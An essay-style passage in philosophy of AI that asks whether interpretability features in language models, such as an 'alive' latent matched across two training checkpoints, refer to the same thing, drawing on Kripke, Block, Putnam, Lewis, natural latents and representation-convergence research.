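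Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reach a favourable conclusion by another route. They separate five things that researchers call "grounding", such as links between words and sensory images, or between words and other words. Only referential grounding, the link between a representation and the thing it represents, answers the question of how a model's states could be about the world. Links to sensory images don't answer it, because the images are also representations, and their connection to the world needs explaining too. They argue that referential grounding requires a state to carry information about something and to have the right history of selection or learning. The information can be second-hand. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because of what others have said and written. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do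 We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem is unsolved.

### The argument that the outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models' outputs mean nothing, because words need a speaker's intentions to have meaning and the models have no such intentions. In one of their examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would say that Sita has said something false, even though the other meaning of "bat" would make her sentence true. Her intention therefore helps to settle what the word means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, because any set of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages.

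Hattiangadi and Schoubye do not object to externalism itself, but they argue that Mandelkern and Linzen leave out a part of Kripke's theory that the aardvark example was meant to illustrate, which is that borrowing a name's reference requires an intention to borrow it. The intention can be implicit, and the speaker needs only an internal concept that explains the use of the word. But they deny that models have even this. The tokeniser, which splits text before the network processes it, follows the frequency of letter sequences and often ignores the boundaries of meaningful units. It also gives "bat" the same code in both senses. The network itself is trained to predict codes, and a network of the same design could as easily be trained on protein sequences. They conclude that readers supply the meaning themselves, by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text.

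The point about "bat" is weaker than it looks, because a token has the same vector in every context only when it enters the network. Later layers combine it with information from the surrounding text, so the activation at "bat" after a passage about cricket differs from the activation after a passage about caves. The same is true of "Muhammad", a name that millions of people share. When no context separates the senses, a model's output may well be indeterminate where Sita's would not be, but that does not show that all outputs are meaningless.

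Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account of implicit intention might also allow language models to have such intentions. They describe an implicit intention as a connection from internal representations to behaviour. A latent that is active for the animal but not for the sports equipment, and that makes the word "bat" more likely, has a connection of that form. They would deny that the latent represents the animal. But the disagreement is then about what makes an internal state a representation rather than about intentions, and examples about speakers like Sita don't settle that.

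Another reply is that a model's text can have meaning even if the model has no intentions. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that even an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the few words before it, can produce text that derives its meaning from what people wrote, much as a photocopy of a book does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a photocopier preserves the original text, whereas a language model responds to statistics that would be the same if the text were in English*. This shows that the model doesn't detect what its training text means, but its outputs could still inherit that meaning, since photocopies are meaningful even though a photocopier can't detect meaning either. Their stronger point is that a model recombines its training text, so we need an explanation of why the result keeps its meaning.

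Philosophers who are more sympathetic to externalism also doubt that an inherited link is enough. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) discusses Koch's argument that names in a model's output inherit their reference from the training data through a mechanism that sustains it. The paper objects that reference seems too thin if it is only a historical link from an output back to an object. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) suggest that the missing element might be functions that involve the world and that the system acquired through learning or selection.

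### What a state was selected to track

Teleosemantics explains content by such functions. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping is why animals with hearts survived. Similarly, a state in a cat's brain represents birds if cats have that state because it helped their ancestors catch birds. Landau and Keren stress that content also depends on a state's consumers, the parts of the system that use it. In the cat, these would include whatever controls stalking and pouncing. If a falling leaf triggers the state, the cat pounces but catches no bird, and the state has misrepresented the leaf as a bird.

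Training can take the place of evolution. At each step, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce its error, so an internal state tends to last if later layers, its consumers, can use it to make better predictions. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the clearest case is fine-tuning for factual accuracy. In a 2026 Brains Blog post about their paper *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they explain that states that help a model give true answers last through this training because of the information they carry about the world.

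They are more cautious about models that have only learned to predict text. A model trained to predict legal moves in a board game may come to track the position on the board, because the position determines which moves are legal. Ordinary text is less closely tied to the facts. If a report falsely says that someone has survived, a model will predict its next word best by relying on what the report says, even though it is false. The "alive" feature in a model without fine-tuning might therefore stand only for being described as alive.

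Because teleosemantics makes content depend on history, it faces a problem posed by the philosopher Donald Davidson. He imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance producing a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human. This Swampman behaves like a person but has no history of selection, so on the classical theory its internal states represent nothing. By the same reasoning, if a random number generator happened to produce the same weights as checkpoint B, the resulting network's features would all match B's but lack their content. Landau and Keren describe Shea's compromise, on which Swampman has no settled content at first but acquires it by interacting with its surroundings and learning from the results. On this view, a network with frozen weights might never acquire settled content.

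Wu (2026) makes a more general objection in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*. Teleosemantics may explain which thing a state represents, but its explanation of how a system comes to represent anything at all relies on the idea of a system that already uses its states as representations. If so, training history could help to choose between possible contents for the "alive" feature without proving that the feature has any content.

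### Errors and wider meanings

According to Wu, a state is a representation in the full sense only if it can misrepresent, and the misrepresentation must count as an error within the system itself, not only for an outside observer. Simple causal theories have difficulty meeting this condition. If a state stands for whatever causes it, and a horse in bad light triggers the dog feature, then the feature stands for "dog, or horse in bad light" and its activation is not an error. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

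Checkpoint A's reading of 6.8 for the brain-dead patient raises the same problem. It might be a mistake by a feature that stands for "alive", a correct response by one that stands for "has a beating heart", or a correct response by one that stands for "alive, or brain-dead on a ventilator".

Teleosemantics appeals to what the feature was selected for, but Fodor objected to this too. A frog snaps at flies, and also at any small, dark, flying thing. If all the small, dark, flying things around it are flies, evolution would have favoured the same frogs whichever of the two the frog's state represents. Heartbeat, breathing and consciousness likewise always went together in A's training text, so training on it could not have rewarded the feature for following one of them rather than the others.

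The way later layers use the feature may help narrow down which property it stood for. If they use it to predict what a person will say next, their success depends on the person being conscious, and if they use it to predict a pulse reading, their success depends on the heart. A large network probably uses the feature for both, in which case there may be no fact about which property it stood for at A.

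The method of scoring SmartCredit's errors can matter too. Suppose that it makes confident mistakes about bitcoin speculators. One could say that its output means "high risk" and is often wrong about speculators, or that it means "bitcoin speculator, or high risk". Cappelen and Dever compare two common measures of error, the Brier score and log-loss. If the network lowers the probability of high risk it assigns to a truly high-risk applicant from 0.01 to 0.001, the Brier penalty rises by less than 2 per cent and the log-loss penalty by 50 per cent. The choice of measure affects which mistakes training tolerates, and Cappelen and Dever allow that it might therefore affect which property the output stands for.

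An externalist who relies on the community's use of "alive" has a simpler answer. If the feature inherits its reference from the word, and brain-dead patients are not alive in the community's sense, then A's reading was an error. Training on hospital text would have exposed the error, because A would have predicted that the patient would wake up and talk. This prediction error may come close to the internal failure that Wu requires. But it measures a failure to predict text, and it would have been just as large if the reports had been false.

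### Two checkpoints with one history

Two checkpoints of one training run share a history, unlike the two planets' models. Training produced B by making many small changes to A, and the "alive" feature at B developed from the one at A. A causal-chain theory therefore favours stable reference. On this theory, the drop from 6.8 to 0.9 would be the correction of a mistake, and the feature's role could change while the feature still stood for being alive. The continuous history would keep the reference stable, and the cosine of 0.97 is at most evidence that the researcher has followed the right feature through that history.

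An unbroken causal history doesn't always settle what a system's outputs refer to. Cappelen and Dever imagine a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its own categories after training, until its outputs differ from many of the original labels. It may have become better at finding cancer than the people who labelled the cases, moved to a category that makes more medical sense than "cancer", or drifted to some pattern in blood chemistry that interests nobody. The causal history is unbroken in all three cases, so it can't by itself tell us whether the outputs are still about cancer. Cappelen and Dever suspect that many such questions have no answer yet, and that the answer will depend on how people decide to talk about these systems.

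The philosopher Gareth Evans used the name "Madagascar" to show that reference can shift without anyone intending it. The name once referred to part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood a report from sailors and applied the name to the island. He meant to use it as others did, unlike someone who names an aardvark "Napoleon". On the simple chain theory, "Madagascar" should still refer to part of the mainland, but it refers to the island.

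Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant source of the information people associate with it. He described a youth nicknamed "Turnip" who leaves a village and never comes back. Years later a stranger settles there, and the older villagers take him for Turnip. At first most of what they associate with the name comes from the youth. As they get to know the stranger, he becomes the dominant source, and the name comes to refer to him.

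Something similar could happen in training. Suppose that most of the text added between A and B came from hospital databases, where "alive" is the status of anyone whose death has not been registered. Healthy, active people also have that status, so they could stay at the top of the feature's list, and its direction might hardly move. On Evans's theory, the feature could now stand for an entry in a database, which would be hidden semantic drift. We couldn't tell whether this had happened by counting passages, because Evans gives some information more weight than the rest. Cappelen and Dever add that which source counts as dominant probably depends on what interpreters care about. If they are right, a feature's reference could change after training had stopped.

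Teleosemantics gives different answers depending on which part of the history counts. If a feature keeps the function for which training first selected it, its reference stays as it was at A, including any indeterminacy. If recent selection counts for more, the hospital passages in the original example may have given the feature a definite reference that it previously lacked, because they were the first to reward it for following brain function when the heart was still beating.

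### From words to features

Most of these arguments concern words, which differ from features in important ways. The word "alive" is a public symbol that people have used for centuries. Every training run builds its own features, and nobody names them or passes them on. Mandelkern and Linzen make no claim about internal states. Cappelen and Dever begin with outputs and leave internal states that never appear as output for later work. Kripke's theory therefore applies most directly to the words a model produces.

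Coelho Mollo and Millière start with internal states and treat the meaning of outputs as dependent on them. Their theory is the easiest to apply to a latent because it requires only that the underlying state carry information and have been selected for carrying it. It also allows for results that no English label would capture. In their 2026 post, they suggest that a model's unusual training may have given it partly or wholly alien contents, which divide up the world differently from human concepts.

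Interpretability researchers often take the connection with the world for granted. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) say that a pattern of activations represents something when it corresponds appropriately to features of the input data "and hence the external world". If "hence" means that correspondence with the text is enough to fix what the pattern stands for, Twin Earth is a counterexample. The two models' activations correspond to the same text in exactly the same way, but the text is about a different world in each case.

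A word and the feature that produces it could even refer to different things. If someone asks checkpoint A whether the brain-dead patient is alive, it may well answer "yes". Suppose the word "alive" has its ordinary reference but the feature behind it stands for a beating heart. The answer is then false, although the feature has responded correctly. A researcher could easily overlook the difference, because the feature's label, "this person is alive", is in English and refers to being alive whatever the feature stands for.

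## Views on which role narrows reference without settling it

Someone can accept the lesson of Twin Earth, that two speakers with the same internal states may refer to different things, and still think that those states help determine reference. On several views, a representation's role limits what it could refer to, and some other factor determines which of those things it does refer to. The views disagree about what that factor is, and therefore about how much a match between features could establish.

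### Role as a function from context to referent

In Ned Block's two-factor theory, a thinker's surroundings settle what a thought refers to. *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (Block, 1986) divides meaning into a conceptual role, which lies entirely inside the head, and a relation to things outside it. Block calls the first factor narrow meaning. If two people each believe "I am in danger of being run over", both will jump aside. Their shared narrow meaning explains why, although each belief is about a different person. If Block believed that Ned Block was in danger but thought he himself was Napoleon, he might stay put, because his belief would be about him but lack the conceptual role that leads people to jump aside.

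Narrow meaning doesn't pick out a referent by itself. Block argues that it determines how the referent depends on the context:

referent = f(context)

For the word "I", the function f from context to referent maps each speaker to that speaker. For "water", f(Earth) = H₂O and f(Twin Earth) = XYZ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* traces this approach to Stephen White and Jerry Fodor, and adds that the context must include the place where the thinker acquired the concept. The traveller who called the liquid on Twin Earth "water" was therefore mistaken, having acquired the concept on Earth. By the same reasoning, the relevant context for a language model is the community that wrote its training text, so running the finished model on another country's hospital records would not change what its features stand for.

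Suppose that the "alive" feature follows the local doctors' criterion wherever its own links leave the matter open. Checkpoint A's links do leave it open, because heartbeat and brain function never come apart in A's text. B's links to ventilators and brain scans arguably settle it. The functions for the two checkpoints would then look like this:

| Doctors' criterion where the text was written | f at A gives | f at B gives |
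|---|---|---|
| Brain function | having a working brain | having a working brain |
| Heartbeat | having a beating heart | having a working brain |

A and B have different functions, but both functions give the same property in a country whose doctors judge by brain function. A researcher could therefore find a difference in role between A and B even though they have the same reference. By contrast, the identical models from the two countries share one function but stand for different properties.

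Even a perfect match of roles thus shows only that f is the same. To conclude that the reference is also the same, a two-factor theorist needs evidence about the contexts, such as who wrote the training text and how they used the word. This evidence is fairly easy to find for two checkpoints of one training run, since B's training text includes all of A's. If the added text came from the same community and the roles matched throughout, the theorist would have good reason to accept that the reference was the same.

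Two-factor theory also faces the problem of holism, since it has to say what makes two roles the same. Block does without the analytic–synthetic distinction and suggests replacing the choice between same and different meaning with degrees of similarity along many dimensions. This works better for roles than for the functions they determine, because A and B could have very similar roles and still give different properties in the bottom row of the table.

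The function is also hard to find. The Stanford entry points out that this account of narrow content gives no procedure for working out a particular state's function. Measuring a network doesn't provide one either, because f covers what the same network would stand for in communities where nobody trained it. It also isn't obvious what should happen when the two factors conflict. A's high reading for the brain-dead patient fits a heartbeat criterion, while the doctors around it may use a brain-function criterion. If context always overrides role, role doesn't limit reference. If role sometimes overrides context, the theory needs a rule for when it does, and Block deliberately leaves the details of the external factor open.

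Fodor accused Block of a "fallacy of subtraction", the assumption that if you remove meaning's relation to the world, what remains is still a kind of meaning. Block replies that this is a dispute about words, and that narrow meaning can help determine meaning without being a kind of it. He wants narrow meaning mainly to explain behaviour. When an Earth speaker and their twin notice that their trousers are on fire, both jump into the nearest swimming pool, whatever liquid is in it. An interpretability researcher who only wants to predict a model's outputs could likewise ignore the second factor, the relation to the world.

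### The permutation argument

W. V. Quine doubted that the facts about a speaker settle reference at all, a thesis he called the inscrutability of reference. In his example, a linguist hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word might refer to rabbits or to attached parts of rabbits, since wherever there is one there is the other. According to Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, Quine's favourite argument was more general. It uses a proxy function, which assigns each object a different object, such as the region of space it occupies. One then reinterprets every name as standing for its object's proxy and adjusts every predicate to match. "The dog is asleep" becomes a claim about a region but is true in the same circumstances as before.

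Hilary Putnam's version only rearranges existing objects. In an example world of three people, Ana is a runner, Ben is the teacher who taught Ana, and Carl is dead. The permutation π sends Ana to Ben, Ben to Carl and Carl to Ana, and we apply it to everything the words stand for.

| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Ana" | Ana | Ben |
| "Ben" | Ben | Carl |
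| "Carl" | Carl | Ana |
| "is alive" | Ana, Ben | Ben, Carl |
| "taught" | Ben taught Ana | the pair Carl, Ben |

"Ana is alive" is true on the ordinary interpretation. On the permuted one, it means that Ben belongs to the group containing Ben and Carl, which is also true. "Carl is alive" is false on both, because the permuted "Carl" refers to Ana, who is outside that group. "Ben taught Ana" stays true because it now concerns Carl and Ben, in that order, the only pair to which the permuted "taught" applies. "Ana taught Ben" stays false.

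The same holds for every sentence in this small language. A simple sentence R(a, b) is true if the things named by a and b, in that order, form one of the pairs to which R applies. The permutation changes the things named and the pairs in the same way, and it never sends two things to one, so the new named pair is among R's new pairs exactly when the old named pair was among its old ones. The truth of a sentence built with "and", "or" or "not" depends only on the truth of its parts. "Everyone" and "someone" still range over the same three people. Since no truth value changes, every valid inference stays valid.

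Putnam argued that reference remains unsettled even if a reinterpretation must preserve the truth value of every sentence in every possible situation, not only the actual one. He reinterpreted "cat" and "mat" so that, whenever a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees. With suitable choices for the remaining situations, "A cat is on a mat" is true in exactly the same possible situations as before, even though "cat" refers to cherries in the actual world.

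For matched features, the argument implies that a complete record of what two models assert and infer would fit an interpretation on which the "alive" feature applies to Carl. Even if both models had the same record, someone could give one the ordinary interpretation and the other the permuted one.

The natural response is that Ana, not Ben, causes people to use the name "Ana". Putnam answered that a theory of causation is just more sentences, and that the permutation can reinterpret "causes" too. I think this misses the point, because the proposal is that the causal connection itself fixes the reference, whether or not anyone has a sentence describing it. But causal connections still leave many possible referents, because whatever a rabbit causes, its attached parts usually cause as well.

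### Natural properties as better candidates

David Lewis replied to Putnam's challenge in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), accepting for the sake of argument his simple setting of things and classes of things. Lewis argued that some classes are better candidates for reference than others, whatever speakers do. The members of the best classes share a natural property, one that makes them truly resemble each other. Having a negative charge is a very natural property, and being either a spoon or a Tuesday is a very unnatural one. For Lewis, the correct interpretation strikes the best balance between making what speakers believe true and assigning natural properties to their words. The ordinary interpretation therefore wins, because Ana and Ben have much in common that Carl lacks, while Ben and Carl belong together only because of π.

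In *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, Williams (2005) argues that the appeal to naturalness, which can look like a rule invented to get the right answer, follows from ideas with independent support but has severe limits. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* replies that Lewis never held the simple formula "meaning is use plus naturalness" and that his actual theory escapes Williams's objections.

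Whoever is right about Lewis, naturalness helps less with the cases that matter for the "alive" feature. It excludes the class of Ben and Carl, but having a beating heart and having a working brain are both legitimate biological properties. If one were much more natural than the other, it would be the better candidate at both checkpoints, and reference could stay the same through large changes in role. A follower of Lewis would therefore take it as evidence of the same reference that the features at A and B are both used in ways that come close to the same natural property. How natural that property is would be a question for biology that no measurement on the network could answer.

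### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) address a related question mathematically in *Natural Latents*. Quine observed that two models of the world can make the same predictions with completely different internal structures, and the paper looks for conditions that guarantee translation between them. A "latent" here is a statistical latent variable, an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain observations, not a unit of a sparse autoencoder.

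Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same two observations, X₁ and X₂. Alice's model explains them with a latent variable Λᴬ and Bob's with Λᴮ. The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. **Agreement.** Both models give every combination of X₁ and X₂ the same probability.
2. **Mediation.** Each latent variable accounts for the whole connection between the observations, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

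Under these assumptions, Alice can be certain that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, whatever latent variable Bob uses, if and only if Λᴬ also satisfies a third condition, redundancy, which means that any single observation is enough to work out Λᴬ. A variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. The standard example is temperature. In a gas at equilibrium, measuring either of two distant regions gives the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one region reveal nothing more about the other.

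Redundancy is sufficient because X₁ and X₂ both contain the information in Λᴬ, and by mediation Bob's variable must contain any information they share. It is necessary because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, since both satisfy mediation trivially. For Λᴬ to be a function of whatever variable Bob chooses, it must therefore be a function of each observation on its own.

The result also holds approximately, with the errors measured in bits. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The two batches nearly always have the same majority result, so knowing one majority leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other on average. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines the first majority to within about 0.12 bits.

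The "alive" feature could be a natural latent for text like A's. Suppose one text is a nurse's note about someone's pulse and another reports a conversation with the same person an hour later. Each shows whether the person is alive, and if that explains the whole connection between them, any model that predicts the two together must contain that information in some form. This would be a good reason to expect a counterpart of the feature in B and in quite different models.

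However, the guarantee covers only observations on which the models agree, and A and B disagree about patients on ventilators. It also concerns average uncertainty. If one in a thousand people with a heartbeat were brain-dead, learning that someone had a heartbeat would leave only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether they were capable of consciousness. By that standard the two properties are almost the same variable, because patients who have a heartbeat but no capacity for consciousness are too rare to change the average much.

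Even exact translatability is a relation between pieces of information. "Is alive" and "is dead" are each a function of the other, but they don't have the same extension. Twins on the two planets could use the same natural latent for "water" and refer to different liquids. Someone who took natural latents as the test of sameness would accept a proof or measurement that each variable determines the other. To show that the variables also refer to the same thing, they would need to say something about which part of the world the observations came from.

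### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that we increasingly find translation of this kind. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (Insulla, Huang and Rosasco, 2025) summarises their Platonic Representation Hypothesis as the claim that networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow and perform better, and that in the limit these representations describe reality accurately. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but notes that nobody agrees on what the representations are converging to.

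In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired the latents of sparse autoencoders from two language models by how closely their activations correlated, then compared the arrangement of the decoder directions in each model. In the middle layers of several pairs of models, the arrangements were much more alike than under random pairings. But they had first removed latent pairs whose strongest tokens were punctuation or padding, and those that shared no keyword among their top five tokens, so the result describes features that already looked alike on their strongest examples.

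Much of the recent dispute is about measurement. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), tabulates the similarity of a model's activations for every pair of inputs, subtracts the averages, and takes the cosine between two models' tables. Another lists each input's nearest neighbours in each model and counts how many the two lists share. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that both the size of the models and the search for the best-matching layers can inflate such scores. They corrected for this by using shuffled data to calculate what scores would arise by chance. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the upward trend in CKA and other global measures then largely disappeared, while the trend in shared neighbours remained, meaning that the models became more alike in which inputs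 they placed close together but not in how close they placed them.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showed in October that the correction itself can remove the global trend when researchers apply it to the highest score over many layers. They think global convergence is still an open question and that shared neighbours are a weak criterion for the hypothesis's strong claim.

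*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which covers models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, is more sceptical. Untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864 and trained ones only 0.612, so training made the models less alike. The remaining similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input, and was strongest on hard problems where the models' reasoning failed. This is good evidence that a high score can come from shared architecture. It is less direct evidence against the hypothesis, which predicts that trained models become more alike as they improve. On balance, there is a strong case that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but whether they share a single geometry is unsettled.

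Convergence on the same structure wouldn't on its own show the same reference, for the reasons in Putnam's permutation and Twin Earth arguments. Insulla and colleagues model "reality" as a space of abstract objects that generates the data, but they also allow a definition on which reality is simply the joint distribution of the data. Models can converge on that distribution even if two different worlds would have produced it. Landau and Keren accordingly prefer a modest reading, on which models may come to share a statistical model of whatever generates their observations. They think a stronger hypothesis would need to examine how systems use their representations in tasks.

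Shared neighbours are also an insensitive test for hidden drift. If ten passages in a test set of a thousand concerned ventilators or bypass machines, and their neighbours at A and B were completely different, the average overlap would drop by only 0.01, provided the other lists stayed the same.

Still, convergence can be part of a good argument. Putnam observes in *Realism and Reason* that earlier scientific theories are very often limiting cases of later ones, which lets us treat their terms as keeping their reference. This is reasonable because the scientists were studying the same world throughout. Two models trained on text written by the same people are in a similar position. On a two-factor theory, convergence would be evidence that the models share a role, and the common source of their text would supply the shared context.

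### The best overall interpretation

Interpretationists begin with the whole system rather than single representations. David Chalmers, in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, traces this tradition from Quine to Donald Davidson, Daniel Dennett and Lewis. On this view, a word or state refers to whatever the best interpretation of the system assigns to it. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* describes a minimal version, on which the best semantic theory is the one that fits, meaning that it pairs sentences with the contents they actually have. Fuller versions add constraints such as naturalness. Davidson relied on charity, the principle that we should interpret others so that most of what they believe is true and reasonable.

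Charity doesn't obviously settle what the "alive" feature stood for at A. Suppose that A, given the ventilator passage, then predicts that the patient will soon be talking. If the feature stood for a beating heart, its reading of 6.8 was correct, but A wrongly treated everyone with a beating heart as able to talk. If it stood for the capacity for consciousness, A correctly linked that capacity to talking but misclassified this patient. A makes one mistake on either interpretation, though an interpreter could break the tie by considering naturalness or how the surrounding community talks. If nothing breaks it, many interpretationists would conclude that A's feature had no determinate reference, and so there is no answer to whether the reference changed.

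An interpretationist would treat a match as some evidence of sameness, because a single interpretation that works for both checkpoints is simpler than two. But that interpretation would have to work for everything the checkpoints do, including on inputs far down the feature's list.

### Reference in profiles and degrees

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* replaces the bare historical link, which it finds too thin, with a referential profile. This is a structured set of descriptions, inferences, social uses and practices of correction that together direct an expression towards something. People who hear "Paris" may think of the Louvre, a childhood holiday or the French government, but they still refer to the same city if their profiles overlap enough for them to tell it from Paris, Texas, and to correct one another's mistakes. A language model has no memories of holidays, but it could acquire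 part of the profile from the way people write.

Block made similarity of role a matter of degree. The profile view goes further and seems to make sameness of reference itself a matter of degree. Hartry Field had earlier suggested that a term can refer partly to each of two things. The profile view also requires different evidence. A label that fits the top-activating examples is weak evidence. The evidence is stronger if changing an internal state changes the model's behaviour in the expected way, as when researchers at Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet and the model kept bringing up the bridge. Evidence that one internal state supports the same fact across different wordings also counts, because a profile should let different descriptions lead to the same thing.

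Both kinds of evidence could be the same at checkpoints A and B. Amplifying the "alive" feature might make either checkpoint write about healthy, active people, and paraphrases about runners and teachers would activate it at both. The difference would appear in the part of the profile that covers correction, such as whether a checkpoint that has called a ventilated patient alive withdraws the claim when given the brain test results. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* offers no measure of overlap and no threshold for it. The overlap needed to tell two cities apart may be far too little to decide whether that patient belongs in the feature's extension.

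## Whether matched features respond to the same things

On most of these theories, it matters what a feature responds to and what its activity does. Researchers usually take a match as evidence that two features agree in both respects. But the common matching methods compare different properties of latents, and two latents can agree perfectly in one property and not at all in another.

### Direction, activation and effect

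Suvorikova and colleagues define their three similarity measures for two SAEs trained on the same layer of one model. Take latent 1 from one SAE and latent 2 from the other, with activations f₁ and f₂ and decoder directions d₁ and d₂ of length 1. Decoder similarity is the cosine between the directions:

s_dec = d₁·d₂

Activation similarity, with "avg" for the average over all inputs, is:

s_act = avg(f₁f₂) / √(avg(f₁²) · avg(f₂²))

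For causal similarity, let F stand for everything the model does after this layer, so that F(a) is the output that follows from activation a. Removing latent 1's contribution changes the output by e₁ = F(a − f₁d₁) − F(a), and removing latent 2's changes it by a corresponding e₂. Then:

s_caus = avg(e₁·e₂) / √(avg‖e₁‖² · avg‖e₂‖²)

Two latents can have a decoder similarity of 1 and an activation similarity of 0. Suppose a model's activations on four passages all lie along one direction g, with strengths 1, 2, 3 and 4. An SAE could reconstruct them exactly with two latents that both have g as their decoder direction, one firing only on the weaker activations and the other only on the stronger ones.

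| Strength along g | Weak-case latent | Strong-case latent | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

If both SAEs contain this pair of latents, the weak-case latent in one and the strong-case latent in the other have the same direction but are never active together.

For the reverse, suppose the model's activations on two passages are (1, 1) and (2, 2). An SAE could reconstruct them with two latents, in directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with activations 1 and 2. The directions are at right angles, so decoder similarity is 0, but activation similarity is (1·1 + 2·2)/√(5·5) = 1. Latents for heartbeat and breathing could be related this way at checkpoint A, where the text never separates the two. These examples prove that neither measure constrains the other, but they don't show how often trained SAEs contain such pairs.

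The three measures are connected when F is linear, which means that it multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix W and perhaps adds a constant. Removing latent 1 then changes the output by −f₁Wd₁. Putting this into the definition gives:

s_caus = s_act × cos(Wd₁, Wd₂)

Two latents that are never active together therefore have a causal similarity of 0, even if their directions are identical. For latents that are active together, causal similarity depends on the angle between their directions after W has acted on them, which can be very different from the angle before. For example, let d₁ point along (8, 1) and d₂ along (8, −1). Their cosine is 63/65, or about 0.97, the same as for the invented "alive" feature. If the later layers use only the second coordinate, the two latents have exactly opposite effects. The later layers of a real language model aren't linear, so the formula is an approximation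 that works best when each latent's contribution is small.

### When the later layers change too

With two SAEs on one model, both latents pass through the same later layers. Two checkpoints can have different later layers, so the linear formula needs a separate matrix for each:

s_caus = s_act × cos(Wᴬdᴬ, Wᴮdᴮ)

Suppose the "alive" feature has the direction (1, 0) and the same activation on every passage at both checkpoints. At A, the later layers leave the two coordinates as they are. At B, they swap them:

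Wᴬ(1, 0) = (1, 0)  Wᴮ(1, 0) = (0, 1)

If the first output coordinate makes words about plans and meals more likely and the second does the same for words about discharge dates, the feature's role has changed completely. Decoder similarity and activation similarity are both 1, but causal similarity is 0. Training changes the weights in small steps, so a complete swap between neighbouring checkpoints is unlikely, but smaller changes could add up over many steps.

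Training could also rotate all of a layer's activations and adjust the layers around it to compensate. The cosine would then fall even though the feature responded to the same inputs and had the same effects. A low cosine therefore doesn't by itself show that a model uses an old concept in a new way, though researchers have sometimes interpreted it as showing this.

A crosscoder latent has only one activation per input, so its activation similarity across checkpoints is 1 by construction. *CHRONOLENS* (Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the consequences. It used crosscoders to compare parliamentary speech in five languages and over two centuries. Each training item combined one sentence from each language, or one from each period. The sentences were matched for length but weren't translations or paraphrases of one another. The crosscoder still learned latents with a direction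 for every language.

Bhatia and colleagues have good evidence that these latents carry information about language. Shifts in the latents over time correlated at 0.72 with shifts in directly measured linguistic statistics, compared with 0.29 for the underlying models' activations. They also compared the classifiers they used to interpret the latents with classifiers trained on shuffled labels. But a crosscoder's design gives a latent the same index number in German and Turkish, whatever the sentences mean.

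### What the strongest examples leave open

Suvorikova and colleagues trained several SAEs, from different random starts, on a very small language model that writes children's stories. They found a pair of latents, one in each of two SAEs, whose top-activating examples would have been misleading. Both latents had "mom", "dad" and "my" among their top tokens.

To compare them, the researchers gave each latent a mass equal to its share of its SAE's total squared activation. An algorithm then moved all the mass of one SAE onto the latents of the other, with a larger penalty for pairs whose activations were less similar. On stories about families, 98.75 per cent of the first latent's mass went to the second, but this was only 54.76 per cent of the mass the second received. The second latent might respond to a wider range of inputs or only be more strongly active on the same ones, and the shared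 top tokens are consistent with both.

More generally, a list of examples always fits more than one property. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with the invented word "grue". Choose some date in the future. A thing is grue if someone examines it before that date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, so the observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the two generalisations make conflicting predictions about emeralds first examined after the date. Examining more emeralds now wouldn't help, because each green one would also be grue.

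Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed just because its definition mentions a date, since someone who had grown up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need a date to define "green". He instead favored "green" because it is entrenched, meaning that people have long used it successfully in predictions.

In the same way, another thousand runners and teachers at the top of the "alive" feature's list would fit both "is alive" and "has a beating heart". Goodman's solution doesn't help here, because the two descriptions are equally well entrenched. Unlike people examining emeralds, researchers can write the deciding case themselves instead of waiting for it, as with the ventilator passage. But they still have to interpret the feature's response.

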